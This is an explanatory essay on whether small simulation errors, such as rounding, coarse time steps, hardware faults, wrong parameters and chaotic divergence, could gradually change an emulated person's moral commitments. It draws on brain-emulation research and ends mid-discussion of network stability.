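# Value drift in emulated minds: could small simulation errors change an uploaded person's moral commitments?

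## Brain emulation and the question of changing values

A brain emulation is a running computer model of one particular brain that reproduces the brain's internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Making one is often called "uploading". Nobody has emulated a human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), usually known as the Roadmap, is still the standard technical account of how somebody might do it. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007.

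Every computer model of a physical system contains errors. In a brain emulation, these errors could prevent it from working at all. They could also add up slowly in an emulation that works well enough for friends and family to accept it as the original (the biological person whose brain was scanned), so that ten years later it holds different values. The values discussed here are moral commitments, which are lasting dispositions to judge and act in a certain way on moral matters, such as keeping a promise when it has become expensive. A single choice or a bad mood is not a moral commitment. Value drift is a lasting change in these commitments that doesn't come from reasons or experiences the person would accept as grounds for it. Few authors have written about exactly this kind of drift, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary brains and small simulations, and applying it to an emulated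 person requires some extrapolation.

### From tissue to program

A neuron is a cell that adds up the electrical signals reaching it and, when the total passes a threshold, sends a brief pulse called a spike down its output fibre. A synapse is a junction through which a spike in one neuron raises or lowers the voltage of the next. Synapses and neurons change with activity, and this change, called plasticity, is how a brain learns. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that alter how neurons respond to their ordinary inputs. They act more slowly than spikes.

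To emulate a brain, builders would first scan it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the usual method. Technicians fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. The scan destroys the brain. Software then aligns the images, traces every neuron through the stack and finds the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. The product is a wiring map, or connectome.

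A wiring map shows which neurons connect but leaves out most of what happens when they do, so it is not yet a working model. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that it lacks, among other details, the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. The builders have to set these parameters using recordings of the living brain, molecular labels in the tissue, or knowledge of similar cells. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that without recordings, the structure alone leaves many of the parameters undetermined.

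The builders then run the model on a computer, which stores the state of every modelled part at one instant, uses rules to calculate their state an instant later, and repeats. A simulated body and surroundings supply the simulated brain's inputs and respond to its outputs.

Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a brain can be emulated without anyone understanding it as a whole. The builders need a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes. Whatever the parts produce together, including a conscience, should then emerge without being designed. This is a concern for preserving values, because a team could produce a working emulation without knowing which of its trillions of parameters encode the person's honesty, and so which ones most need to be accurate.

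### What would count as success

In the Roadmap's usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes that produce them, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

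A model trained on a kind person's diary may give kind answers to familiar questions and almost anything to unfamiliar ones. That would be a failure to copy the person's values rather than value drift, which presupposes that the copying worked. A successful copy does not need to behave identically to the original afterwards. The Roadmap allows the two to diverge through noise or chaos, provided the emulation stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

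Sandberg and Bostrom rank levels of success in brain emulation. The lowest are parts lists, scans and databases, followed by a model that shows brain-like activity such as slow-wave sleep. Four of the higher levels are relevant to values.

- A *species-generic* emulation (level 4) shows the full range of typical human behaviour and can learn as humans do, but it need not resemble anyone in particular.
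- An *individual* emulation (level 5) produces activity more similar to that of the original brain than to that of any other, and keeps most of the person's memories and skills.
- A *social role-fit* emulation (level 6a) can take over some role, such as a job. In the limiting case, outsiders who knew the person cannot tell the emulation's responses from the person's own.
- A *personal identity* emulation (level 6c) really is a continuation of the original person, or at least a surviving successor.

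Level 6b falls between the last two and is an emulation with conscious experience of the same kind as the original's. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside all of level 6 because it is poorly understood and hard to turn into tests, and they say it is not obvious how far success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve any of it.

None of the levels explicitly mentions moral commitments. Level 5 sets a comparative standard, so an emulation whose scruples about lying had weakened could easily pass, because it would still resemble the original far more than it resembled anyone else. The test with old acquaintances comes closer to covering moral commitments, but it takes place at one time, and drift takes years. The 2025 report's scales for rating models include one for personality-defining characteristics and one for how long a model can go on learning, from seconds to years, but Zanichelli and colleagues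 explicitly say that they do not address the preservation of personality.

To describe how much detail a successful emulation would need, the Roadmap adapts a scale of eleven levels that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. At level 1 the model consists of large information-processing modules, and at level 11 it includes quantum interactions between molecules. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons with changing synapses; level 5 adds the ion channels and currents of each neuron's membrane; level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism. In an informal poll, the workshop participants converged on levels 4 to 6, which they thought would need scans at a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that at least the early emulations might have to go down to levels 8 or 9, which track the state and position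 of protein complexes.

A show of hands in 2007 is weak evidence, but nothing stronger has replaced it, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the necessary level of detail an unresolved question. The poll rests on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which holds that there is a level below which finer detail does not affect what happens above. They acknowledge that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

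Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to an individual brain, but that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to include features such as protein-level adaptation. Slow processes of this kind help determine how synapses change over weeks and years. A model might therefore be detailed enough to talk and reason like the person at first but too coarse to age like the person, including in how its values change. Nobody has shown that one level of detail is enough for both.

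### What exists in late 2026

Modellers have come closest to emulating very small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues describe BAAIWorm, a model of 136 of the about 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. The model includes 14 types of ion channel and is joined to a simulated body with 96 muscles. It reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. At the time of their report, worm models could predict activity only seconds ahead, and none included neuropeptides, a large family of signalling molecules that the worm relies on heavily.

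In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain into a model of more than 127,400 neurons and some 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same properties and fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. Even so, the model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, mainly about feeding and grooming. Its neurons stay silent until stimulated, and it leaves out neuromodulation beyond excitation and inhibition. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a fly-brain model of 139,255 neurons walking and grooming in a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), this model has no plasticity and cannot form a memory.

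In September 2026 a map of more than 166,000 neurons from an adult male fly came out, and TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reported that developers were already using it to play the video game Doom. Other demonstrations followed, including one in which a fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault reviewed those whose code he could find, thought most were unimpressive as neuroscience, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw.

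Simulations of mammal brains can be very large, but they bear little resemblance to any individual's brain. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, cite a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They ran a model at the scale of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model does not reproduce any particular person's brain, because its structure comes from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot resolve synapses, and the program saves memory by regenerating connections from a rule instead of storing them. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole brain. When it was released in 2024, researchers had fully checked only 104 of its cells.

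An earlier human-scale model, which Zanichelli and colleagues also describe, comes a little nearer to a person's judgements. Its makers trained it to predict how participants rated emotional images, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.655. By the report's definitions, matching outputs in this way is characteristic of a simulation. The model also ran at least 65 times slower than real time, so simulating one year would take at least 65 years.

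Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to brain emulation. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of large brain models, describes detailed spiking models as poorly suited to fitting to individual subjects, but an emulation has to match a particular person. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human brain emulation is a few decades away.

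None of these models can show whether values would drift. A network whose synapses never change can store almost no lasting change, so the steady behaviour of a simulated fly does not show that an uploaded person's values would be stable. Even the first recognised emulation might not settle the question. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, web edition) summarises the minimum for an emulation as nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map, diverse cell types, at least simple model neurons, and the timescale of spikes. This minimum does not include plasticity or neuromodulation, so an emulation could meet it with synapses that never change.

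### How many glitches are too many?

The practical question of how good an emulation must be is older than any of these models. In *How good an emulation is required?*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, a contributor had been reading about how much processing power it takes to imitate an old games console faithfully. The contributor thought brains might be harder, since an adaptable system could come to depend on odd details of timing and chemistry. The contributor asked whether it would be better to emulate one human faithfully or ten with occasional glitches, such as no longer being able to enjoy music. The post also asked how free of glitches an emulation should be before you give up your body for it, before you let it use heavy machinery, and before you set it to work on "FAI" (friendly AI, then a common name for advanced AI that is safe for humanity).

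One commenter proposed judging emulations by their accident rates. If human drivers of asphalt spreaders have one serious accident in 10,000 hours and emulated drivers have one in 100, the emulations need stricter tests; if they have one in a million, further effort is probably wasted. For work on AI, the same commenter asked only that emulations be less prone to glitches than humans, many of whom suffer a mental disorder at some point in their lives. Accident rates are a sensible test for spreading asphalt, where accidents are visible and fairly frequent, but they are much less useful for detecting a slow change of values, which may cause no accident for years. Another commenter worried that a glitch in the "gullibility section" might lead an emulated person to give away all their money or to rewrite their own code in ways that are hard to undo.

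In the most relevant reply, a commenter argued that there are realistically only two cases. If the emulation is not good enough, errors compound and the problem is obvious within minutes. If it is good enough, negative feedback in the brain suppresses the errors and the emulation is as good as the original. The commenter admitted to having taken one introductory neuroscience course and to relying on intuition. Value drift falls under a third case, which the commenter mentioned but considered unlikely, in which errors build up so slowly that it takes a long time for anyone to notice a difference in behaviour.

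The hope behind the 2011 question persists. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a recent memo on the same forum, considers emulations as a way to scale up trusted human thinking during a critical period. This use depends on trust in the original person, and anyone who vouches for that person can vouch only for the values they had on the day of the scan.

### The worry as an argument

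None of these authors sets the worry out step by step. Put in order, it needs five premises.

1. Errors persist in a running emulation.
2. They grow.
3. The growth reaches whatever carries the person's values.
4. The result is a change the person would neither have undergone anyway nor endorse.
5. Nobody notices or corrects it in time.

Each can fail while the others hold. The builders might find and repair a mistaken setting in the first week, so that no error persists. Errors might continue at every step without growing, because they average out or because the emulated brain returns to normal on its own, as the 2011 commenter guessed. They might grow without affecting values. After an hour, the emulation might be thinking about lunch when the original would have been thinking about the garden, but both would still believe that lying is wrong. The emulation's values might also change in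 a way the original's would have, such as becoming more patient with other people's failings, or change because of a good argument, in which case the person would call it growth. And a real, unwelcome change might still be obvious to a spouse, who tells the operators, who restore an earlier saved copy.

An argument with this many steps is weaker than it seems. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be about one in three. Nobody has measured these chances, and they are unlikely to be equal.

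The argument requires errors that change a person's values without being noticed, and these two requirements are in tension. Large errors are more likely to grow and affect the person's values, but they are also more likely to produce odd behaviour that somebody notices. Tiny errors easily escape notice but may never amount to anything. The argument therefore needs errors of intermediate size, persistent enough to change a person but gradual enough that the person seems much the same from month to month. Whether such errors exist depends on the kind of error. Rounding errors in the arithmetic might average out harmlessly, while in the same emulation one wrong setting makes synapses strengthen slightly too readily every day for years.

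## The kinds of error in an emulation and which can be removed

Value drift requires errors that persist while the emulation runs, and whether an error persists depends largely on its source. Numerical errors are differences between the exact solution of the model's equations and what the computer calculates. Builders can reduce them by using more computing power. Model errors are differences between the real brain and the equations or parameter values used to represent it. More computing power doesn't reduce these errors, because the equations or parameter values would still be wrong.

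Errors also differ in whether they average out to zero (noise) or keep pushing in the same direction (bias). Finally, they differ in what they alter, which can be the emulation's momentary activity (its voltages and spikes), its stored parameters (its wiring and the strengths of its synapses), or its update rule (the equations that calculate each state from the one before). No author sorts the errors in exactly this way, but most of the errors come from six sources.

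| Source of error | When it strikes | Noise or bias | What it alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed or false synapses in the scan | Once, before the emulation starts | Bias if the software misses more synapses than it invents | Stored parameters |
| Biology left out of the model | At every step | Bias | Update rule |
| Wrong parameter values | Once, when the builders set them, but they act at every step | Bias in any one cell or synapse; may cancel across many | Stored parameters, or the update rule if the value governs learning |
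| Finite time steps | At every step | Often bias | Momentary activity |
| Rounding | At every step | Noise if the stored numbers are fine enough; otherwise often bias | Momentary activity and stored parameters |
| Hardware faults | Rarely, at random moments | Noise | Anything in memory |

The entries for noise and bias describe only typical cases. Constant biases in individual synapses largely cancel in a neuron's total input if the builders overestimate the strength of some synapses and underestimate others, but not if their method underestimates every synapse by 5 per cent. The categories in the last column can also overlap once the emulation is learning. Synapses change according to the spikes that pass through them, so an error in momentary activity can cause a lasting change in the stored parameters.

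### Time steps

A computer advances the model in time steps and calculates nothing between them. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the length of the step as a free choice that modellers often make by rule of thumb. Halving the step typically doubles the computing, but the gain in accuracy depends on the method. *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* (2020) uses a method whose error shrinks with the square of the step, so halving the step leaves about a quarter of the error. In its model of a neuron from the striatum, a region deep in the brain, steps of 0.05 milliseconds gave incorrect results. The spike began to take the right shape at 0.03 milliseconds, and the modellers used 0.005.

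A time step that works in a short simulation can fail in a longer one. *Circuits and mechanisms for TMS-induced corticospinal waves* (2024) models how magnetic pulses to the head send waves of activity down the spinal cord. The researchers started from an earlier model that used steps of 0.1 milliseconds, found that the network became unstable in their longer simulations, and cut the step to 0.01 milliseconds. To choose that value, they fed single model neurons random input for 20 simulated seconds at steps between 0.001 and 0.2 milliseconds, and compared the number, spacing and timing of the spikes with those at the finest step. The run at the finest step can be called a reference run, which is a run of the same model, at higher precision or in more detail, used as the standard of comparison.

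Coarse time steps can make simulated neurons fire in artificial synchrony, an effect modellers have studied especially closely. Many simulators allow spikes only at the ticks of a simulated clock, so two neurons that should fire 0.02 milliseconds apart may fire at the same tick. In 1998 David Hansel and colleagues showed that this can make a whole network more synchronous than its equations imply. Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007) extended the analysis in a network of 128 neurons, each exciting all the others. They simulated ten seconds of activity and measured how closely the neurons' voltages rose and fell together in the last five, on a scale from 0 to 1. With spikes tied to ticks about 0.03 milliseconds apart, the measured synchrony was considerably wrong. A method that calculates when a spike falls between two ticks gave the correct synchrony even with steps eight times as long.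 To keep the error in synchrony to about 1 per cent, the simulation had to time each neuron's spikes to within about 0.01 milliseconds. The makers of NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of spiking neurons, have since published the experiment as runnable code in *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations*.

The clock can also move two spikes further apart if they fall just on either side of a tick, but the net effect is extra synchrony, so the error is a bias. Many learning rules strengthen a synapse when the neurons it connects fire close together, so in an emulation with plasticity, false synchrony might cause false learning. Nobody has shown this, and the 128 neurons had fixed synapses. The error also vanished as the network approached the unsynchronised firing usually seen in models of the cortex.

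Coarse time steps can also lose spikes, because a neuron's voltage may cross the threshold and fall back between two steps without the simulator registering it. NEST's *Questions and answers about precise neurons* reports that a method published by Hanuschkin and colleagues in 2010 loses up to five spikes a second in a network of about 10,000 neurons and 15 million synapses. If each neuron fires around ten times a second, that is at most one spike in 20,000. The loss is also a bias, because the method never adds false spikes to offset the missed ones. Some methods lose no spikes, but they work only for a simple class of model neuron. In certain more realistic models, the voltage rises so sharply at the threshold that in practice no spikes are missed.

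Other numerical errors stay hidden until a simulation has run for a long time. Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, in which the gaps between neighbouring values widen as the values grow. Morrison and colleagues point out that a spike time stored this way becomes less accurate the longer the simulation runs. A clock that counts milliseconds in the common 32-bit format can move only in steps of 8 milliseconds after a day, and about 33 seconds after ten years. A one-minute test would not reveal the problem. Morrison and colleagues avoid it, with almost no extra computation, by storing each spike time as a whole number of steps and a separate small offset.

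The developers of NEST think that noise in the brain does not excuse errors in simulating it, because a model is distinct from its simulation. The modeller should write any noise into the equations, and the computer should then solve them accurately. This matters for values because a modeller can make sure that added noise averages to zero, while a careless solver's errors may not average to zero. The developers accept that no solver can reproduce the exact sequence of spikes in a large network, where even adding numbers in a different order soon changes the pattern. Accuracy here means getting the network's overall behaviour right, and many questions need only moderate precision for that.

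### Rounding

A computer stores each quantity in a limited number of bits and rounds off the rest. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this need not matter. If a continuous signal is stored in M bits, the ratio of signal to rounding noise is approximately

20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels,

or about 6 decibels for each bit. Eight bits distinguish 256 levels and give 48 decibels, which means that the signal is about 250 times as large as the rounding noise. For comparison, Sandberg and Bostrom note that electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly fluctuate by millivolts as neurons fire, against a background noise of tens of microvolts. A ratio of 100 to 1 is 40 decibels, so seven bits would already put the rounding below the background. They conclude that builders can fairly easily keep rounding below the brain's natural noise, which comes from unreliable synapses, heat and electrical interference.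 Standard 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps 52 bits for the digits of a number, gives more than 300 decibels.

The formula assumes that rounding errors are spread evenly and so behave like noise. This is reasonable for a voltage, which swings widely from moment to moment, but it can fail for a synapse, whose strength changes by tiny amounts over a long time.

Suppose a synapse's strength lies between 0 and 1 and the computer stores it in 8 bits, which allows 256 values about 0.004 apart. Suppose also that each learning event should raise the strength by 0.001. The computer adds 0.001 and then rounds to the nearest available value, which is the old one. This happens at every event, so a thousand events that should raise the strength from 0 to 1 leave it at 0.

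More bits would solve most of the problem. With 16 bits, the values are about 0.000015 apart, and each update of 0.001 comes out only 0.7 per cent too large. This error is still a bias, because every update rounds in the same direction, but each extra bit roughly halves the largest possible error.

Another solution is stochastic rounding, which removes the bias but adds noise. The computer rounds up or down at random, with a probability that depends on how close the exact value is to each neighbour. In the 8-bit example, 0.001 is about a quarter of the way to the next value, so about one event in four raises the strength by a whole step and the rest leave it unchanged. After 500 events the strength will average the correct 0.5, but any one synapse will typically be off by about 0.04.

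*Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations* (Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on a standard model neuron. The tests ran on SpiNNaker, a computer built for simulating networks of neurons. Its processors handle only whole numbers directly, so they represent fractions in fixed steps. Across a range of firing patterns and solution methods, stochastic rounding gave smaller errors in spike timing than either rounding to the nearest step or ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Six random bits per rounding were enough. The team also found that one cause of inaccuracy in its earlier work was the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, which rounded down by default both when it converted constants and when it multiplied. An emulation could easily acquire a bias this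 way without anyone choosing it.

Studies of learning with coarse synapses bear more directly on drift. *Is a 4-Bit Synaptic Weight Resolution Enough?* (Pfeil, Potjans and colleagues, 2012) examined a chip that stores each synapse's strength as one of 16 values. One pair of spikes changes the strength too little to reach the next value, so the chip adds up the effects of many pairs before making a single jump. If it adds up too few, rounding creates "dead" values that a synapse can never leave, and if it adds up too many, the jumps skip over values. With 8 bits, one pair was enough to change the stored value.

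Pfeil and colleagues then simulated a neuron with inputs from ten cells that tended to fire together and ten that fired independently. Over 2,000 simulated seconds, learning should strengthen the synapses from the first ten more than the others. This happened with 4-bit synapses, although the coarse values changed how strongly the first ten cells' firing had to be correlated before the two groups of synapses differed clearly.

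Their warning about asymmetry is more worrying for values. Learning rules both strengthen and weaken synapses, and rounding can affect the two differently. If the 8-bit synapse strengthens by 0.003 once for every three times it weakens by 0.001, the changes should cancel out. But rounding to the nearest value turns each strengthening into 0.004 and each weakening into zero, so a synapse halfway up the scale reaches its maximum in fewer than 130 of these cycles. The emulation is in effect running a different learning rule from the one its builders wrote.

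Randomness helps here too. In *Reward-based learning under hardware constraints* (2013), 4-bit synapses with ordinary updates limited how well a network learned. Six bits matched the performance of continuous values, and 4 bits with random updates came close, falling short only because of the added noise. *An Adaptive STDP Learning Rule for Neuromorphic Systems* (2021) reports a different remedy, using spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a family of rules that change a synapse according to the order and timing of spikes. Coarse synapses made a network worse at detecting patterns, but adjusting how the rule weakened synapses during learning restored its performance at 4 bits. That is sensible for a pattern detector, but in an emulation it would mean changing how the person learns in order to save memory.

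Even the most reassuring result about precision offers only limited reassurance about emulations. In *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight resolution*, Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2021) simulated 15 minutes of activity in the circuit under one square millimetre of cortex, with nearly 80,000 neurons and about 10,000 synapses on each. They replaced every synaptic strength with the nearest of a few permitted values, then compared firing rates, spike irregularity and spike correlations with those in a reference run at full precision.

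When they simply divided up a wide range of synaptic strengths, they needed 16 values to match the reference. With only two, the values were so far apart that they exaggerated the variety among synapses. When they chose the values to preserve the original spread, two were enough. In a version where neurons also differed in how many inputs they received, one value was enough, so every synapse of a given type had the same strength.

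If every synapse in a brain had the average strength for its type, the brain would lose whatever its owner had stored in the differences between synapses. The circuit passed because Dasbach and colleagues counted an error as significant only if it exceeded the difference between two randomly generated versions of the same circuit. They call features specific to one version "meaningless". This is the right standard for research on cortex in general, but an emulation has to preserve those specific features, so normal firing statistics cannot show that its synapses are precise enough. The synapses in this study were also fixed. Dasbach and colleagues point out that simulating learning over days or years would take unreasonably long, so experiments like theirs cannot yet test precision on the timescale of value drift.

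Builders can therefore make rounding errors tiny, but the extra precision takes more memory. At 64 bits each, the strengths of 100 trillion synapses fill 800 terabytes, and at 8 bits each they fill 100 terabytes. Linssen and Koene note that some models already use 8 bits or fewer, sometimes only one, because small savings per synapse add up to large savings in hardware and power.

### Hardware faults

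Computers sometimes make mistakes, for example when a stray particle flips a bit in memory. The harm depends on which bit flips. If a synapse's strength is stored in 8 bits, flipping the last bit changes the strength by 0.004, while flipping the first changes it by 0.5.

Engineers know how to deal with such faults. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of whether advanced AI could preserve a set of values for millions of years, describes the simplest method. Operators break a computation into parts, run each part on several separate pieces of hardware, and pass on the most common output.

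With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail together. If each copy fails independently with probability p, each of the three possible pairs fails with probability p², so the fault rate falls from p to about 3p² (exactly, 3p² − 2p³). A rate of one in a thousand becomes about three in a million. Because a vote follows every part, a fault in one part does not carry over into the next.

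Suppose an emulation stores 100 trillion synaptic strengths at 32 bits each, and each bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. About 32,000 bits would flip every day. If the operators kept three copies and repaired them daily by majority vote, a wrong bit would survive the vote roughly once in 3,000 years.

Longer computations need more copies to stay equally safe. Each additional copy cuts the error rate by a constant factor, so the hardware needed for w operations grows only in proportion to log(w), and the total number of operations grows in proportion to w log(w). Each tenfold increase in a computation's length therefore adds the same amount of hardware. Forethought adds that ordinary hardware is already so reliable that few people bother with redundant copies.

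The method requires the stored values to be discrete, so it would not directly protect an emulation on analogue hardware, which represents quantities as continuous voltages. It also requires the faults to be independent. One fire can destroy three copies in the same building, so Forethought recommends keeping copies in distant places to protect against accidents on that scale.

Independence is hard to achieve in an emulation because the vote works only if the copies calculate exactly the same thing. According to the developers of NEST, two machines that calculate exponentials slightly differently soon produce different spikes, so three healthy copies on different systems would disagree constantly. The operators would need identical arithmetic in all three, and identical random numbers if they used stochastic rounding. But copies that share their arithmetic and software also share every bug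 in them, and the vote cannot catch a mistake that all three make.

Forethought states that error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. Its main limit is that it does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing. If the builders have given the emulation the wrong sensitivity to serotonin, all three copies will calculate the same wrong result, and a vote among them will not detect the error.

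### Errors in the model

Missed synapses are the simplest model error because they enter only once, during reconstruction. Linssen and Koene cite the wiring map of a fruit fly larva's brain, where human proofreaders found signs that the reconstruction had left out some connections. They think such errors may matter in total even if they are rare relative to the volume scanned, depending on where they fall and how robustly the brain stores information. The likely result is lost or distorted memories. Any damage to a moral commitment would occur before the emulation wakes, so it would be a copying failure rather than drift. Builders who keep the images can search them later with better software, but they would have to fit any recovered synapses into a brain that has gone on learning without them.

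Losing the brain's activity at the moment of scanning is also a one-off error. Sandberg and Bostrom expect it to cause amnesia for the period just before the scan, but doubt it would do worse, because people have recovered from comas and from near-drownings in cold water in which their brain activity temporarily stopped.

Biology that the builders leave out causes an error at every step. Sandberg and Bostrom informally estimate that an emulation will very likely need to include short-term changes in synapses, along with neuromodulators and ion channels that nobody has yet discovered. They think it is somewhat likely to need chemicals that diffuse through the fluid between cells, the body's chemical environment, and the growth and remodelling of neurons. They think it may also need glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Modelling every interaction among neuromodulators is probably crucial,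 in their view, since these affect mood and learning. In 2008 researchers knew of more than 200 such substances, and the Roadmap cites an estimate that they would find around 50 more transmitters.

An emulation that leaves out the growth of new neurons might still pass early tests. New neurons take more than a week to have an effect, so Sandberg and Bostrom think builders could probably ignore them if the emulation only has to work faithfully for a few days. Similarly, the branches on which neurons receive their inputs grow and retract over months.

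Simplification is a milder form of omission. Detailed models divide each neuron into thousands of small compartments, and modellers merge some of them to save computing. They cannot tell from the simulation itself when they have made a neuron too simple. Linssen and Koene report that the error rises gradually as the number of compartments falls, and that there is no established rule for how many are enough.

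Wrong parameters may be the hardest errors to notice, because a value that is wrong for one person can still be within the normal range. Linssen and Koene discuss a gene called COMT, which codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. People have different versions of the gene, and researchers have linked the difference to working memory. If the builders couldn't measure how fast a particular person's brain cleared dopamine, they would probably use a typical figure. The emulation would then clear dopamine at a healthy rate that wasn't the person's own, and no test for malfunction would detect the error.

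Linssen and Koene also suspect that errors too small to matter on their own could matter together. Their evidence is that hundreds of places in the genome are associated with intelligence, each accounting for a tiny part of it. The comparison is loose, since genes shape a brain from before birth, while a wrong parameter acts on an already developed adult brain. But it does show that many small influences can add up to a noticeable psychological difference when enough of them have effects in the same direction.

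Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model may be accurate enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. This standard works for errors that behave like noise. But a bias that is far smaller than the noise on any given day can still have an accumulated effect that exceeds it over the years, if nothing corrects it.

Builders can measure a numerical error by rerunning the emulation at higher precision and comparing the results. They can shorten the time steps, add bits or take a vote among copies until the error affects only the exact timing of spikes. A more detailed run can also expose a simplification, but only if somebody already knows which detail to put back. The rest of the model has to be checked against the living brain, which the usual kind of scan destroys. Builders then have only the recordings and behavioural tests made before the scan, and Linssen and Koene propose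 a programme of such tests. This evidence can help reduce model error, but it can't show that none is left. The premise that errors persist therefore rests mainly on wrong parameters and missing biology, especially in the rules by which synapses change. These errors are biases that act every day the emulation learns.

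## Why an emulation stops matching the original moment by moment

A single rounding error, never repeated, may make an emulation's activity diverge from the original's, perhaps within seconds. Divergence is the growing moment-by-moment difference between two runs of the same brain, or between an emulation and the original. The usual scan destroys the original, so its emulation can only be compared with what the biological brain would have been doing if it had lived. Two runs of a simulation are easier to compare, because modellers can start both from the same state and change one detail. Most of the evidence on divergence comes from such experiments.

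### How fast a small difference grows

A system is chaotic if two almost identical states of it move apart exponentially. If the states differ by d₀ at the start, then after t seconds they differ by about

d(t) = d₀ · exp(λt).

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a tiny difference grows. The system is chaotic if λ is positive, but if λ is negative, the difference shrinks and the two runs return to the same path. The formula stops applying once the runs differ as much as two unrelated moments in the same brain's life, because they can't get much further apart than that.

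Suppose that λ is 10 per second, a value chosen only for illustration. A difference then grows by a factor of about 2.7 every tenth of a second. On a scale where 1 means complete divergence, a rounding error in standard 64-bit (double) precision starts at about 10⁻¹⁶ and reaches 1 after ln(10¹⁶)/10 seconds, or about 3.7 seconds. Quadruple precision uses twice as many bits, and its rounding error starts at about 10⁻³⁴, but that error still reaches 1 in about 7.8 seconds.

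Each extra decimal digit therefore delays the divergence by 0.23 seconds. To stay on the exact trajectory for a day, the computer would have to store every number to about 375,000 digits, and that would address only rounding errors. If a mistake in the scan made the emulation's activity differ from the original's by one part in a thousand, the two would diverge completely in 0.7 seconds at any precision. A smaller λ lengthens all these times in proportion, but even at 1 per second, an emulation running in double precision would match the original for only 37 seconds.

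### What one spike can change

These calculations assume that brains are chaotic, and the evidence for that comes largely from experiments that disturb single neurons. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from neurons in the barrel cortex of living rats, the area that processes touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. Inhibition must soon cancel most of this increase, because otherwise every stray spike would cause a seizure. By then, however, different neurons are firing. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably carries information mainly in firing rates, because precise spike timing is so easily disturbed.

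A simulation, unlike a rat's brain, can be run twice from the same state, with and without an extra spike. Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, did this with a model of a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. It simulated the cortex and the thalamus, a structure that relays most sensory signals to the cortex. With all noise switched off, adding a single spike to one run eventually changed the activity of every neuron. After 400 milliseconds, the total electrical activity of the two runs differed by one standard deviation on average. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the choice of neuron made no significant difference. Larger networks diverged faster. A smaller disturbance, the voltage change caused by a single synaptic input, took longer to spread and often had no effect.

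A real brain is always noisy. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, modelled a small block of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They included the randomness of real synapses, which often release no transmitter when a spike arrives. When they resumed the model twice from the same saved state with different random numbers, the neurons' voltages were more than halfway to complete divergence within 20 milliseconds. With the same random numbers in both runs, one extra spike still made the runs diverge, but more slowly. So did a tiny pulse of current that moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds, a shift that coarse time steps could easily cause.

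Some networks can absorb very small disturbances. Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, studied networks of up to 100,000 simple neurons that all inhibited one another. Every relevant Lyapunov exponent was negative, so a small enough disturbance died away, typically within tens of milliseconds. But when they suppressed a single spike, the run without it diverged exponentially from the original. For neurons that each receive 1,000 inputs and fire ten times a second, their formula gives a divergence rate of about 9,000 per second, 900 times the λ in the illustration above.

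Monteforte and Wolf explain this by picturing the network's possible histories as a tangle of narrow tubes. A disturbance that stays inside its tube dies out, and one that leaves the tube puts the network on a different path. If ε is the size of the disturbance and r is the typical radius of a tube, the probability of leaving is

P = 1 − exp(−ε/r).

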